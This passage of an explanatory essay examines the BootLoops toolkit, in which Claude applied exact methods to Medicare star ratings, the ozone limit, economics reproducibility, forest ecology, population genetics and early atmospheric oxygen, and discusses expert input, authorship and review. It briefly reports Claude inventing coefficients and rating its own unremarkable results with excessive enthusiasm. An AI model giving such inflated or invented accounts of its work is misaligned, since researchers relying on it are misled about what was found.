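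An exact method has existed since 1958. It relies on the fact that the best bins for a single score never interleave, so each is an unbroken run of the sorted scores. Let $E(j,k)$ be the smallest squared error for the lowest $j$ scores in $k$ bins, and let $S(i+1,j)$ be the squared error of a single bin holding scores $i+1$ to $j$. Then

$$E(j,k)=\min_{i<j}\left[E(i,k-1)+S(i+1,j)\right].$$

The program tries every possible top bin and adds the best result for the scores below it, which it has already calculated. The six hospitals have four possible top bins.

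| Scores in the top bin | Error in the top bin | Smallest error for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 8, 12 | 8 | 4.67 | 12.67 |
| 7, 8, 12 | 14 | 0.50 | 14.50 |
| 4, 7, 8, 12 | 32.75 | 0 | 32.75 |

These four rows cover all ten ways to divide the scores, so no split can do better than 5.17. With 500 scores and five bins, there are about 2.6 billion ways to place the cut points, but the method needs only about half a million steps.

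Medicare doesn't use the exact method, and it uses different methods for different ratings. For health plans and drug plans, the federal regulation, as published on the legal site FindLaw, specifies hierarchical clustering with mean resampling. Hierarchical clustering starts with every score in its own group and merges groups until the right number is left. A common version, Ward's method, always chooses the merger that raises the squared error least. It finds the best split of the six scores above, but it can miss the best split of other scores because it never undoes a merger. With scores of 0, 3, 5 and 8 and two bins, it begins by joining 3 and 5 and ends with a squared error of 12.67. The best split, {0, 3} and {5, 8}, has an error of 9.

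The agency then uses mean resampling, which moves the result away from the optimum to make the cut points less sensitive to a few unusual plans. It divides the scores at random into ten groups, repeats the clustering ten times with a different group left out each time, and averages the cut points. For established measures, a "guardrail" also limits how far a cut point can move from one year to the next. A published cut point can therefore follow the regulation exactly and still differ from the best one by Schwartz's criterion. To check whether the agency followed its procedure, an auditor would need the random groups as well as the scores.

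Hospitals have a separate rating, which does use k-means. Medisolv, a company that sells quality-reporting software, explains that the 2026 version divides each set of comparable hospitals into five groups. A new rule then limits hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety to four stars, which affected 15 hospitals.

An undated personal web page, *cms star ratings*, criticises an earlier version of the hospital rating for a more basic problem. The agency's program ran k-means in the statistics package SAS, whose default settings stopped it after one round, before the groups had settled. The final ratings therefore depended on the order of the hospitals in the data file. If that is right, those ratings fall under Schwartz's second verdict, since nobody could have reproduced them from the scores without knowing the order.

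Schwartz's companion manuscript is called *Stars misaligned: Medicare star ratings and the exact optimum of their clustering criterion*. The title suggests he found published cut points that differ from the optimum, but *BootLoops* does not report how many differ or how many ratings would change.

### The ozone limit

The US limit for ozone in outdoor air is 70 parts per billion. Whether a monitoring site meets the limit depends on its design value, which is a three-year average. The value for each year is the fourth-highest daily maximum of the eight-hour average.

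The federal rule truncates the design value, dropping the decimals instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. A site with annual values of 70, 71 and 71 has an average of 70.67, which truncates to 70, so the site passes. Ordinary rounding would give 71, and the site would fail.

At this last step, the choice matters only for sites whose three annual values add up to exactly 212. Lower totals pass under either convention, and higher totals fail under both. But the rule also drops decimals from the hourly readings and the eight-hour averages. For example, if a monitor measures 70.9 for four hours and 71.9 for the next four, the true average is 71.4. Dropping the decimals first leaves four readings of 70 and four of 71, which average 70.5, and the rule then cuts that to 70.

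Truncation can remove almost 1 from each hourly reading, up to 7/8 from an eight-hour average and up to 2/3 from the three-year average. In the extreme case, a site could pass with an untruncated design value of just over 72.5.

Truncation also makes tiny floating-point errors more serious. In Python, multiplying 0.29 by 100 gives 28.999999999999996, which truncates to 28. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give the correct result, 29. Schwartz therefore repeats the entire calculation in exact fractions, starting from the public monitoring data, to determine how truncation affects which sites meet the standard.

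The convention is a policy choice, and regulators have chosen differently for other pollutants. A table from Iowa DNR, the state's environmental agency, shows that federal rules call for rounding carbon monoxide and lead values to the nearest unit of the required precision. Values for PM10, a class of airborne particles, are rounded to the nearest 10 micrograms per cubic metre, so a reading of 154 meets a limit of 150. Rounding is therefore not always stricter than truncation.

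California has its own eight-hour ozone standard, also 0.070 parts per million, but the California Air Resources Board generally rounds. A value of 70.6 parts per billion counts as 70 under the federal rule and as 71 in California.

The companion manuscript on this question is *How truncation and rounding affect attainment of the U.S. ozone standard*. *BootLoops* doesn't give the number of sites that would change status if the federal rule required rounding instead of truncation. That number would describe the rule's effect on the recorded readings. Near the limit, the monitors' measurement error may be as large as the digits being rounded or truncated, and exact arithmetic can't remove it.

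### Checking 4,452 economics articles

Schwartz's largest check of published numbers is the economics project with Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Jesse Shapiro of Harvard. Sina calls it an "AI data editor", after the data editors at economics journals who rerun the calculations behind new articles before publication. The project covers articles since 2000 in five leading journals, including the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. Most earlier studies of this kind covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

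According to Sina, the system translated about 30,000 programs from commercial packages such as MATLAB and Stata into open-source code, then compared almost every number in the articles' tables with the new output. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 articles or their appendices (78 percent).

That percentage is a poor guide to how serious the discrepancies are, because a single mismatched number puts an article on the list. A small slip in an appendix counts as much as a reversed sign in the main result. The abstract and introduction of the September 2026 working paper don't break down the discrepancies by size, but they mention a separate evaluation in which a language model assessed a sample of the articles, focusing on how stable their conclusions are.

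Even a low mismatch rate would flag a high percentage of articles. If an article contains 200 numbers, and each has an independent 0.75 percent chance of a mismatch, about 78 percent of such articles will have at least one. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) counted individual values from business journals rather than flagged articles. The original code reproduced 279 of 301 printed values exactly, or 93 percent. At that rate, an article with only twenty numbers would have a 78 percent chance of containing a mismatch.

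Papers that check fewer numbers per article also report much better results. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that reproduced 87 percent of 92 political science studies from start to finish. The workflow tested at most three regressions per study, and the failures came from incomplete files.

Some of the economics discrepancies may come from the workflow rather than the articles. Translating a program can change its output if the two packages use different conventions. For the values 2, 4 and 6, Stata gives a standard deviation of 2, while Python's NumPy library gives 1.63 by default because it divides the sum of squared deviations by 3 instead of 2. Schwartz and colleagues treat successful reproduction partly as a check that the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a failure can mean that the workflow misinterpreted the code. They are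 still correcting the workflow as they learn from individual cases. The calculations are largely complete for the articles but less so for the appendices, so the number of discrepancies may change.

The project also tested how much the results depend on single data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100 percent. Estimates close to zero easily change this much. An effect that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200 percent, although both values may mean "almost no effect". To judge how much a change matters, a reader would need to know whether the estimate was the article's main result.

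The search for better methods is the part of the project most like BootLoops. In 1,324 articles, the workflow found a mathematical improvement, such as an exact expression for something the economists had approximated, and in 308 of them this improved performance more than tenfold. In 1,535 articles, it found a more efficient way to program the same method, which made the program more than ten times faster in 252 of them.

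The economics project nevertheless appears to be separate from the toolkit. It has its own workflow and public repository, MetaEconomics, and the working paper introduces it without mentioning BootLoops. In *BootLoops*, Schwartz thanks Andrews and Shapiro for advice and collaboration but doesn't list economics among the toolkit's applications. Sina lists it among the projects that had moved beyond exact integrals to broader "Claude-shaped" work. The project's results are therefore evidence of what a language model can do with published code and data, and don't test the programs in BootLoops.

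## Working with experts to find questions that matter

An audit starts from a question that somebody has already asked, because a regulator or an author has published the number being checked. In many of the other BootLoops projects, Claude first found that a method from physics or mathematics fitted a calculation in another field, and people asked only afterwards whether anyone in that field wanted the answer.

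### From 400 candidates to 36 manuscripts

As the toolkit grew, Schwartz asked Claude to look for problems outside physics that it could handle. Of about 400 candidates, 36 led to manuscripts. Claude was good at matching a known method to a new problem but much worse at judging what the match was worth. Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, reports that Claude favoured old, highly cited debates.

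A likely reason is that a long dispute produces hundreds of papers, most of them written while the outcome was still open. Once specialists have made up their minds, they tend to move on without publishing a paper saying so. A model that relies only on the literature can easily mistake a settled dispute for an open one.

The specialists Schwartz consulted outside physics told him that the result was correct but not very interesting. They mostly found no technical mistakes of the kind he had caught in "Vibe physics". The summary of his new essay describes many of the connections as "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first".

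The toolkit's own tests can't detect this problem, because a formula that nobody needs can still match an independent calculation to thirty digits. Experts may also approve of the mathematics without checking everything else, and a biologist who finds a method convincing has not necessarily checked the code. According to Zinner, Schwartz describes all 36 manuscripts as still undergoing exploration and verification.

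### How fast a forest changes

Ecologists have long disagreed about why some tropical forests contain hundreds of tree species. One explanation is that each species has its own niche, such as a tolerance for shade or a preference for a certain soil. In 2001, Stephen Hubbell proposed that such differences might not matter. In his neutral theory, every tree has the same chances of dying and reproducing, whatever its species, and species become common or rare by luck. Morrow calls this process ecological drift in *Neutral and Niche Theory in Community Ecology*, and notes that critics often dismiss the theory as unrealistic without explaining what would make a theory realistic.

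The theory predicts how many trees each species should have. In its simplest version, we can build a sample one tree at a time. If the sample contains $J$ trees, the next tree belongs to a new species with probability $\theta/(\theta+J)$, where $\theta$ measures the diversity of the region. It belongs to a particular species that already has $n$ trees with probability $n/(\theta+J)$. With $\theta=1$, three trees belong to the same species with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ and to three different species with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. In the remaining half of cases, there are two species.

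This version assumes that seeds travel freely. In a real forest, most seeds fall near the parent, so the trees in a plot descend from a limited number of immigrants. Rampal Etienne's 2005 formula accounts for this. Nobody can observe how many immigrants a species in the plot descends from, so the formula adds up all the possibilities.

Suppose a plot has 200 species with 100 trees each. Each species may descend from any number of immigrants between 1 and 100, which gives $100^{200}=10^{400}$ combinations. Grouping them by the total number of immigrants leaves only 19,801 terms. But some coefficients are above $10^{3000}$, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic can only store numbers up to about $10^{308}$.

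Ecologists usually approximate this likelihood by Monte Carlo. Schwartz points out that it also obeys an exact recurrence, which relates the probability of one set of species counts to the probabilities of similar sets. Sina says that nobody had solved Etienne's equation for a large real dataset in twenty years. Zinner writes more cautiously that the calculation was too heavy to do at scale and that ecologists had other ways to test the theory.

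Claude applied the equation to Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where ecologists have studied a 50-hectare plot for decades. The island's variety of trees had inspired Hubbell, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Key to Species Diversity May Be in Their Similarities* (2023). Claude found that the mix of tree species changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows. Sina and Zinner both give this figure, but they took it from Schwartz's essay and don't give an error range. Schwartz doesn't report the figure in *BootLoops*.

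The exact meaning of the 4.5 matters. Etienne's formula describes species counts at one time, while a rate of change requires at least two censuses and a prediction of how much the counts would change between them by luck alone. For example, a forest might have 20,000 trees, of which 1,000 belong to one species. Between two censuses, 2,000 trees die at random, and the species of each replacement is chosen at random in proportion to how common each species was before. On average, the species loses 100 trees and gains 100, but its total typically changes by about 13 through luck.

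If 4.5 is the ratio between real changes and this typical change, the species would gain or lose about 60 trees. If it is a ratio of variances, which are in squared units, the species would typically gain or lose only about 28. Either value would contradict neutral theory, but the second is much closer to what the theory predicts. Readers should check how the manuscript defines the ratio before quoting it.

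Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. O'Dwyer had studied why neutral models often reproduce real patterns of diversity so well even though they ignore almost everything about how organisms live. The calculation impressed him, but he expected it to "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", because they already knew, though less precisely, that luck alone couldn't account for the changes in a real forest.

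O'Dwyer then suggested subtracting the calculated neutral prediction from the data, rather than using it to test neutral theory. The remainder should contain the effects of selection, competition and differences between species. If 4.5 is a ratio of variances, for instance, luck accounts for about 22 percent of the variance, and ecologists can study what causes the other 78 percent.

Precision is more useful for this question than for the original one. A rough estimate is enough to show that a forest changes several times faster than the neutral prediction. But when someone subtracts that prediction, any error in it stays in the remainder and may look like a biological effect.

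Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude then built a minimal model of the trees' life histories, the schedules on which organisms grow, reproduce and die. Quanta Magazine describes earlier research in which competing species could share an ecosystem if their lifespans and numbers of offspring lined up in the right way. The new model therefore follows a line of research O'Dwyer already knew well.

Sina says that the model agrees closely with the measurements but gives no figures. Good agreement with one forest is also limited evidence. In *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?*, Alroy fitted four models of species abundance to one-hectare pieces of the same plot. Three were established models that rest on quite different assumptions, yet all three had been used to describe the plot before. The fourth, his own new model, made better predictions than they did. Schwartz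 and O'Dwyer are now trying to extend their model to other forests. Predictions made before anyone fits the model to those forests would be a much better test.

### Pairs of neighbouring mutations

The population-genetics project also began with an exact solution to an old problem. A mutation creates a new allele, or version of a piece of DNA. Natural selection tends to keep harmful alleles rare. To measure this, geneticists count how many mutations appear on exactly one of the chromosomes in their sample, how many on exactly two, and so on. These counts form the site-frequency spectrum. Without selection, the expected counts are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

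Stanley Sawyer and Daniel Hartl published the standard theory for alleles under selection in 1992. In a sample of $n$ chromosomes, the expected number of mutations that occur on exactly $i$ of them is proportional to

$$\binom{n}{i}\int_0^1x^{i-1}(1-x)^{n-i-1}\,\frac{1-e^{-2\gamma(1-x)}}{1-e^{-2\gamma}}\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of the population's chromosomes that carry the mutation, and $\gamma$ is the strength of selection, which is negative for harmful mutations. The powers of $x$ and $1-x$ are familiar from the coin example. For two chromosomes and $i=1$, the integral gives

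$$\frac{2}{1-e^{-2\gamma}}-\frac1\gamma.$$

This approaches 1 as selection disappears. At $\gamma=-10$ it is about 0.1, so there are about a tenth as many harmful mutations of this strength as there would be without selection.

Large samples are harder. Take 100 chromosomes, no selection, and mutations that occur on only one of them. The integral is then

$$\int_0^1(1-x)^{99}\,dx=\frac1{100}.$$

If a program first multiplies out the 99th power, it gets positive and negative terms as large as $10^{27}$, which must cancel to leave 0.01. Sixteen digits of precision are far too few for that. This case has an obvious shortcut, but selection makes such cancellations harder to avoid, so Schwartz uses exact fractions.

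Claude applied the exact solution to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variation. Sina reports that the data covered the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people, or almost 1.5 million copies of most chromosomes. Claude assessed the results very enthusiastically. Schwartz was less sure and wrote to three biologists. His Harvard colleague Michael Desai eventually joined the project.

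Desai liked the mathematics too but thought the original question had limited scientific value. He suggested studying how pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome are related. The site-frequency spectrum can't show this because it counts each mutation separately. Suppose two mutations each occur on 40 percent of chromosomes. Then 16 percent of chromosomes carry both if the mutations are independent, and 40 percent do if they always occur together, but the spectrum is the same in either case.

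Neighbouring mutations tend to stay together because people inherit long stretches of DNA intact. Two processes can separate them when the body makes egg or sperm cells. In a crossover, the two copies of a chromosome exchange everything beyond a certain point. In gene conversion, a short stretch of one copy overwrites the matching stretch of the other, and the DNA on either side stays in place.

A simplified calculation shows why gene conversion matters most for close neighbours. Suppose each conversion copies 300 bases, and conversions start five times as often as crossovers. If two mutations are 100 bases apart, a crossover can separate them at 100 places. A conversion separates them if the copied stretch includes one mutation but not the other, which happens from 200 starting points. Because conversions also start five times as often, they separate this pair ten times as often as crossovers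 do. For mutations 100,000 bases apart, there are 100,000 places for a crossover and only 600 starting points for a conversion, so conversions add 3 percent to the rate of separation by crossovers. A model that leaves out gene conversion may therefore work well for distant pairs but badly for close ones.

Desai's question needed methods that the project hadn't used before. One of them, the inequality certificate, comes from computer-assisted proofs in pure mathematics. A certificate rewrites an expression so that its limit becomes obvious. For example,

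$$x^2-4x+5=(x-2)^2+1,$$

so the expression on the left can never be less than 1. Finding a certificate may take a long search, but anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets.

The new question also needed different data, because databases such as gnomAD mostly publish totals for each mutation, and studying pairs requires data on which mutations occur on the same chromosome. Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs of neighbouring mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human DNA. Gene conversion could explain about 95 percent of the deviations from the standard model of ancestry.

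Geneticists have known about gene conversion for decades, but the size of its effect may be news. Sina writes that almost all the classic statistical analyses of linked mutations ignore it, including those that geneticists use to reconstruct ancient populations and locate disease genes. If the 95 percent figure is right, some of those analyses may need correction, particularly those that rely on mutations close together.

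Counting 5.7 billion pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pairs overlap and all come from the same 113 people. For example, if 20 million mutations were each paired with the next 285, there would be 5.7 billion pairs, and each mutation would be in about 570 of them.

The 95 percent is a share of the deviations, not of the pairs. If the standard model already predicted most pairs well, gene conversion might explain nearly all of a small discrepancy. Some other process might also produce part of the pattern, such as a single copying error that creates two neighbouring mutations at once. Repeating the analysis with people from another part of the world would help test the explanation.

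*BootLoops* includes none of these results. It lists a companion manuscript that Schwartz wrote with Desai, *An exact solution for the site-frequency spectrum of a selected allele*, but that manuscript is about the original problem. The solution is still useful for testing population-genetics software, as described in the previous section.

### Oxygen in the early atmosphere

A third collaboration concerned the Great Oxidation, the first lasting rise of oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, about 2.4 billion years ago. Schwartz and the geochemist David Johnston wrote the companion manuscript *The Great Oxidation from a minimal ocean-atmosphere model*. Schwartz used the Krawczyk test from the previous section to study the model's equilibria.

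An equilibrium is an oxygen level at which production and loss balance. A made-up example shows why the number of equilibria matters. Let $x$ be the oxygen level and $p$ the rate of production, and suppose that the rate of loss is $x^3-6x^2+11x$. The level then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=p-\left(x^3-6x^2+11x\right).$$

With $p=6$, production and loss balance at $x=1$, 2 and 3. The levels 1 and 3 are stable, so the atmosphere returns to them after a small disturbance. At 2, the smallest disturbance sends the level towards 1 or 3. If production rises by 7 percent, to 6.4, the two lower equilibria disappear, leaving only one, at about 3.16. An atmosphere that started at 1 would end up with more than three times as much oxygen.

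Just before the jump, at $p=6.38$, the two lower equilibria are close together, at about 1.37 and 1.48. In a model with many variables, an ordinary numerical solver might find only one of two equilibria this close, or report an equilibrium where production and loss nearly balance but never do. The Krawczyk test can prove that each of two small intervals contains exactly one equilibrium. Ball arithmetic can then rule out others by showing that $dx/dt$ is never zero in the rest of the range.

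None of this shows whether the formula for oxygen loss matches what happened on the early Earth. That depends on which reactions removed oxygen, how fast they ran at different oxygen levels, and what evidence survives in ancient rocks. A proof about a badly chosen formula would be correct but be no use to geologists. A project like this needs an expert from the start, when someone decides what to put into the model.

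### Who contributed what

The two biology projects have the best record of how the work changed after an expert joined.

| | Ecology | Population genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's first calculation | Test of neutral theory on Barro Colorado | Exact site-frequency spectrum, applied to gnomAD |
| The expert's response | Ecologists already knew that luck was not enough | The question had limited scientific value |
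| The expert's proposal | Study what remains after subtracting the neutral prediction | Study pairs of neighbouring mutations |
| Data for the new question | The same forest, with others to follow | 113 Gambian genomes |
| Outcome | A minimal model of tree life histories | Gene conversion explains about 95 percent of the deviations |

O'Dwyer and Desai knew what their colleagues already accepted, which is often hard to find in print, and they could see what else the method might be good for. O'Dwyer kept the calculation but changed its purpose, and Desai applied the general approach to a different object of study. Their knowledge also helps with interpretation, such as judging whether a remainder is more likely to come from competition between trees or from census errors.

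Claude found the original connections, wrote the code and did the calculations. It also supplied further methods when the question changed, such as the inequality certificates.

Schwartz decided where to search and when to stop trusting his own judgment, and found the experts. In the ecology project, he also translated between Claude and O'Dwyer, and joked that he had been reduced to a "Claude operator". He also had to manage how long Claude spent on calculations. Zinner reports that Claude's estimates of how long a calculation would take were unreliable. With practice, Schwartz learned when to let it continue and when to push it to look for a better method.

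An ecologist who learned to use the toolkit could do both Schwartz's job and O'Dwyer's. Schwartz filled both roles in physics, where he knew which integrals were worth computing.

This way of working depends on a supply of experts, and Schwartz writes that he still doesn't know how to train graduate students. He now gives Claude tasks he might once have given them. Zinner points out that weeks of writing code may have taught Schwartz things that a twenty-minute calculation would not. There is little direct evidence either way. Zinner cites an analysis of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, in which papers associated with AI had about two junior authors instead of nearly three. Junior scientists who adopted AI also became project leaders about 1.4 years earlier. Most of the papers date from before generative AI, so the analysis is limited evidence about projects like these.

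### When to call in an expert and what to ask

A November 2026 audit of astrophysics papers is an example of consulting experts too late. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how Casey Handmer used Claude Opus 5.5 to check published papers for mistakes. Claude screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. It examined only 659 in detail, but the audit reported 872 major errors in them, or about 1.3 per paper.

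Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims. The first, from a paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies has changed over time, was that the paper's simulations matched observations. Torrey thought this wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He didn't consider the claim an error, even though he had coauthored one of the papers that the audit listed as criticising it. Claude's correction relied heavily on one method of calibrating the measurements, but astronomers generally avoid depending on any single calibration because each has known uncertainties.

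Torrey looked only at papers he already knew, so his comments don't show how many of the 872 errors are real. But he found the problems quickly, and Handmer could have asked someone like him about the first ten before publishing the total.

A good time to consult an expert is when the model has finished one small, checked example. Any earlier, the expert has nothing definite to judge, and once a full study is done, everyone has a reason to defend the original question. In both biology projects, the expert changed the question after Claude had analysed a large dataset.

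If the user has to build a new scientific model, as for early oxygen, an expert should be involved even earlier to help choose what goes into it. If economists or biologists are already on the team, as in the economics project, they can judge the question before any calculation begins. A field expert is less urgent when a rule already defines the calculation, as with the ozone limit, but someone who knows the rule should still check that the program follows it.

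It is worth asking the expert to predict the result before seeing it. Had O'Dwyer said beforehand that a real forest must change faster than neutral theory allows, Schwartz would have known at once that a ratio of 4.5 was not surprising. Other useful questions are:

- Is this still an open question, or have most people in the field stopped arguing about it?
- Which possible answer would change what you do next?
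- Are these the data you would use, and what are their known faults?
- What else could cause the same pattern?
- If you could calculate this quantity exactly, what would you use it for?

The last question is probably the most valuable, since both O'Dwyer and Desai answered something like it. Asking it also makes better use of an expert's time than asking them to approve a finished paper.

The best person to ask is someone who regularly works with the same kind of data or with the method the new calculation would replace. Paul Lewis, for example, had helped develop stepping-stone sampling before he worked with Schwartz on phylogenetics. When specialists disagree, as they do about neutral theory, it is worth asking more than one. The user should show each of them the result and the strongest objection to it so far, and ask whether the objection is fatal.

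## Taking responsibility for the manuscripts and getting them checked by others

Some of the experts Schwartz consulted became coauthors, so someone from the field has agreed to answer for the result. Claude worked on all the projects but is not an author of *BootLoops* or of any companion manuscript it cites.

Schwartz discloses in the acknowledgments of *BootLoops* that he wrote the paper with help from Claude Fable 5.1, and that AI wrote the whole toolkit except the forks of public packages. He takes full responsibility for the paper and the toolkit. Anthropic funded the work, but BootLoops is not an official Anthropic project, and the company does not endorse its results or views.

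### Why Claude is not an author

Schwartz could not have listed Claude as an author on arXiv, the public server where physicists and other scientists post papers. Under a policy arXiv announced in January 2023, everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all its contents, however they produced them. A language model can do much of the work behind a paper, but it has no reputation to lose and can't withdraw a paper that turns out to be wrong.

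Researchers can take responsibility for a result without understanding it. In *LLMs and the work of science*, Bresnahan (2026) argues that using a language model reveals very little by itself about the quality of research, and that it matters more what the researchers tested, whether others can reproduce it, and whether the authors "understand and accept responsibility for it". Schwartz can understand a Feynman integral and take responsibility for it. Sina reports that in other fields Schwartz had no way to refute Claude's claims.

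Taking responsibility for the code also doesn't mean that Schwartz has read every line. Most of the safeguards that *BootLoops* describes test the programs' output. These tests are strong for the integrals but much weaker for a statistical model that may not suit its data.

Anthropic sells Claude and published both of Schwartz's essays about working with it, so it benefits if scientists believe that Claude is good at research. The funding can't change the thirtieth digit of an integral, which anyone can recompute, but it could affect which projects receive attention and how much credit the model gets. But Schwartz has written openly about Claude's invented coefficients and its enthusiasm for unimportant results, which a company would be unlikely to choose to advertise.

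### Which manuscripts have an expert among the authors

Schwartz cites 17 of the 36 companion manuscripts in *BootLoops*. He is the only author of eleven and shares the other six with specialists.

| Authors | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Schwartz alone, on physics and numerical methods | Feynman integrals (three manuscripts), the reduction program Seedling, string flux vacua, the ball-arithmetic program Baller |
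| Schwartz alone, on other fields | Medicare star ratings, the ozone limit, clinical trials, shared authorship, the Voynich manuscript |
| Schwartz, Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis | Evolutionary trees (two manuscripts) |
| Schwartz and Subhabrata Sen | Mixture models |
| Schwartz and Martin Hemberg | Bursts of gene activity |
| Schwartz and Michael Desai | Alleles under selection |
| Schwartz and David Johnston | Oxygen in the early atmosphere |

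The five manuscripts that Schwartz signed alone on subjects outside physics need the most care, though not equally. Public rules define the calculations for ozone and Medicare, so a reader can compare each step with the regulation. Still, a specialist could catch a mistake that an outsider might miss. For example, Medicare clusters health plans and hospitals by different methods, and someone who confused them would get an exact result for the wrong procedure.

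The exact error rate of a clinical trial follows from its published design. Someone who runs trials would know better whether the researchers kept to that design or whether the publication leaves out a rule that affects the result.

The manuscripts on shared authorship and the Voynich manuscript depend more on judgment. A different prior can change the Bayes factor about a hundredfold, as it did for the counts of the Greek verb *egeneto*. A scholar who knows the texts can say which assumptions are reasonable and how much one writer's habits normally vary. Readers should be most cautious about the conclusions of these two manuscripts until such a scholar has examined them.

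Coauthors can't replace an outside reviewer, because they may not have checked the code and they want their own paper to succeed. But Edwards and Lewis, for instance, have put their names on the manuscripts on evolutionary trees, so colleagues who find an error will expect an answer from them as well as from Schwartz.

People who appear only in the acknowledgments have made no such commitment. Schwartz thanks 23 people for "advice and collaboration". Six are the coauthors in the table, and two more, Noam Elkies and Thomas Grimm, are writing the paper on the Watson integral with him. Schwartz doesn't say what each of the other 15 did. Any of them may have worked on a project for weeks, or may have answered a single question and never seen the final draft. An adviser may even disagree with the conclusion. James O'Dwyer changed the whole direction of the forest project, but he is listed like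 everyone else.

Sina counts 19 collaborators. If they are all on the list of 23 people, at least four of the 23 seem to have given only advice. Some of the 15 may also be coauthors of the 19 manuscripts that *BootLoops* doesn't cite. To find out who is responsible for a particular result, a reader has to check that manuscript's author list and acknowledgments.

### What has happened since the release

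Schwartz still regards the manuscripts as provisional. *BootLoops* cites each companion manuscript with an address on the project's website and lists no journal for any of them.

Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no paper that cites BootLoops or independently reproduces its results. A search for four of the companion manuscripts found none of them there. The evidence for the results therefore still comes mainly from Schwartz, Claude and their collaborators. The lack of a reproduction is not a sign that the results are wrong, because two months is a short time for another group to learn the toolkit, repeat a calculation and write it up.

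Where a manuscript is posted affects how easily readers can follow corrections. arXiv keeps dated earlier versions of a paper, so anyone can compare them. The owner of an ordinary website can replace a file without leaving a record. Anyone who cites a companion manuscript should therefore record the date and keep a copy. GitHub preserves the code's history, and users can report bugs on its issue pages. Before relying on a program, it is worth checking for reported problems and whether a published result used the current version.

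News reports about BootLoops are not independent confirmation, because Sina and Zinner took their figures for the biology projects from Schwartz's essay. O'Dwyer and Desai criticised the first versions of those projects but then joined them, so someone else will have to review the results.

Rerunning the toolkit would not be enough for a useful reproduction. It can reveal a missing file or a mistyped number, but the programs return the same output for the same input, so it will repeat any bug in the code. A stronger test would start from the manuscript's description and the original data, and use software that Claude didn't write for BootLoops.

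### Can anyone review 36 manuscripts in 18 fields?

Schwartz and his collaborators finished nearly three manuscripts a week, 36 in total. Reviewers can handle that many. The American Economic Association has a laboratory that checks the data and code behind its journals' articles, and it now handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*. At that pace, it would get through 36 in about five weeks. It has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, or 1.6 per manuscript, which means many need a second check after the authors make changes.

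But that laboratory works for one association of economists, whose articles have a lot in common. The BootLoops manuscripts cover 18 fields, and a reviewer who can judge the calculation on evolutionary trees may know nothing about ozone monitors. Some manuscripts need two kinds of expertise, because a biologist may be unable to follow a method from particle physics and a physicist may not notice that the biological question is an old one. Schwartz built BootLoops because few people know both fields, and that shortage also makes its results hard to review.

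Outside checks also take a lot of labour. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur (2026) worked with 375 coauthors to reproduce 110 articles and test how well their results held up under other reasonable analyses. That is 3.4 people per article, and checking the BootLoops manuscripts at the same ratio would take about 120 people. The comparison is rough, since many of the coauthors probably spent only a small part of their time on the project.

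Journals are already short of reviewers. Bresnahan describes an essay by Anna Wexler about manuscripts whose fluent prose hides weak reasoning that reviewers take a long time to find. AI may be making the shortage worse by speeding up the earlier stages of research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

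### How much of the checking AI can do

Language models can do some of the reviewing. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that anyone can now ask Claude Code to repeat a paper's analysis and then try variations. A multiverse analysis, in which statisticians run every reasonable version of an analysis to see how much the answer changes, would suit the manuscript on shared authorship well. A reviewer could have a model repeat the calculation with other priors, lists of function words and ways of dividing the text. If the preferred division won in nearly every version, the choice of assumptions would matter much less.

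It would be better to use a model from another company to check the manuscript, and to give it the manuscript without the BootLoops code. Even then, Claude and the other model may make the same mistake, as Claude, GPT and Gemini did in "Vibe physics".

Models are less reliable at judging the quality of research. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that AI might relieve the crisis in peer review but has problems of its own. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared automated judgments with those of working scientists. The study invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that language models had generated from their papers. In response, 6,749 scientists rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and whether they would adopt it.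 Automated evaluators, including the best models available, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Asking the models to play a scientist, or letting them look up more literature, helped only slightly.

A small model that Evans trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models and was about as consistent as human reviewers. A journal could perhaps use a similar model to sort submissions. But the scientists tended to favour ideas like their own, and a model trained on their ratings may learn the same preference. That would put BootLoops manuscripts at a disadvantage, because they bring in methods from other fields.

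Unless prompted, none of the models in the study proposed a null hypothesis, which is the possibility that an effect doesn't exist. A good reviewer should consider it early. In the forest project, for example, a reviewer might ask whether census errors alone could produce some of the changes that the model attributes to the trees' life histories.

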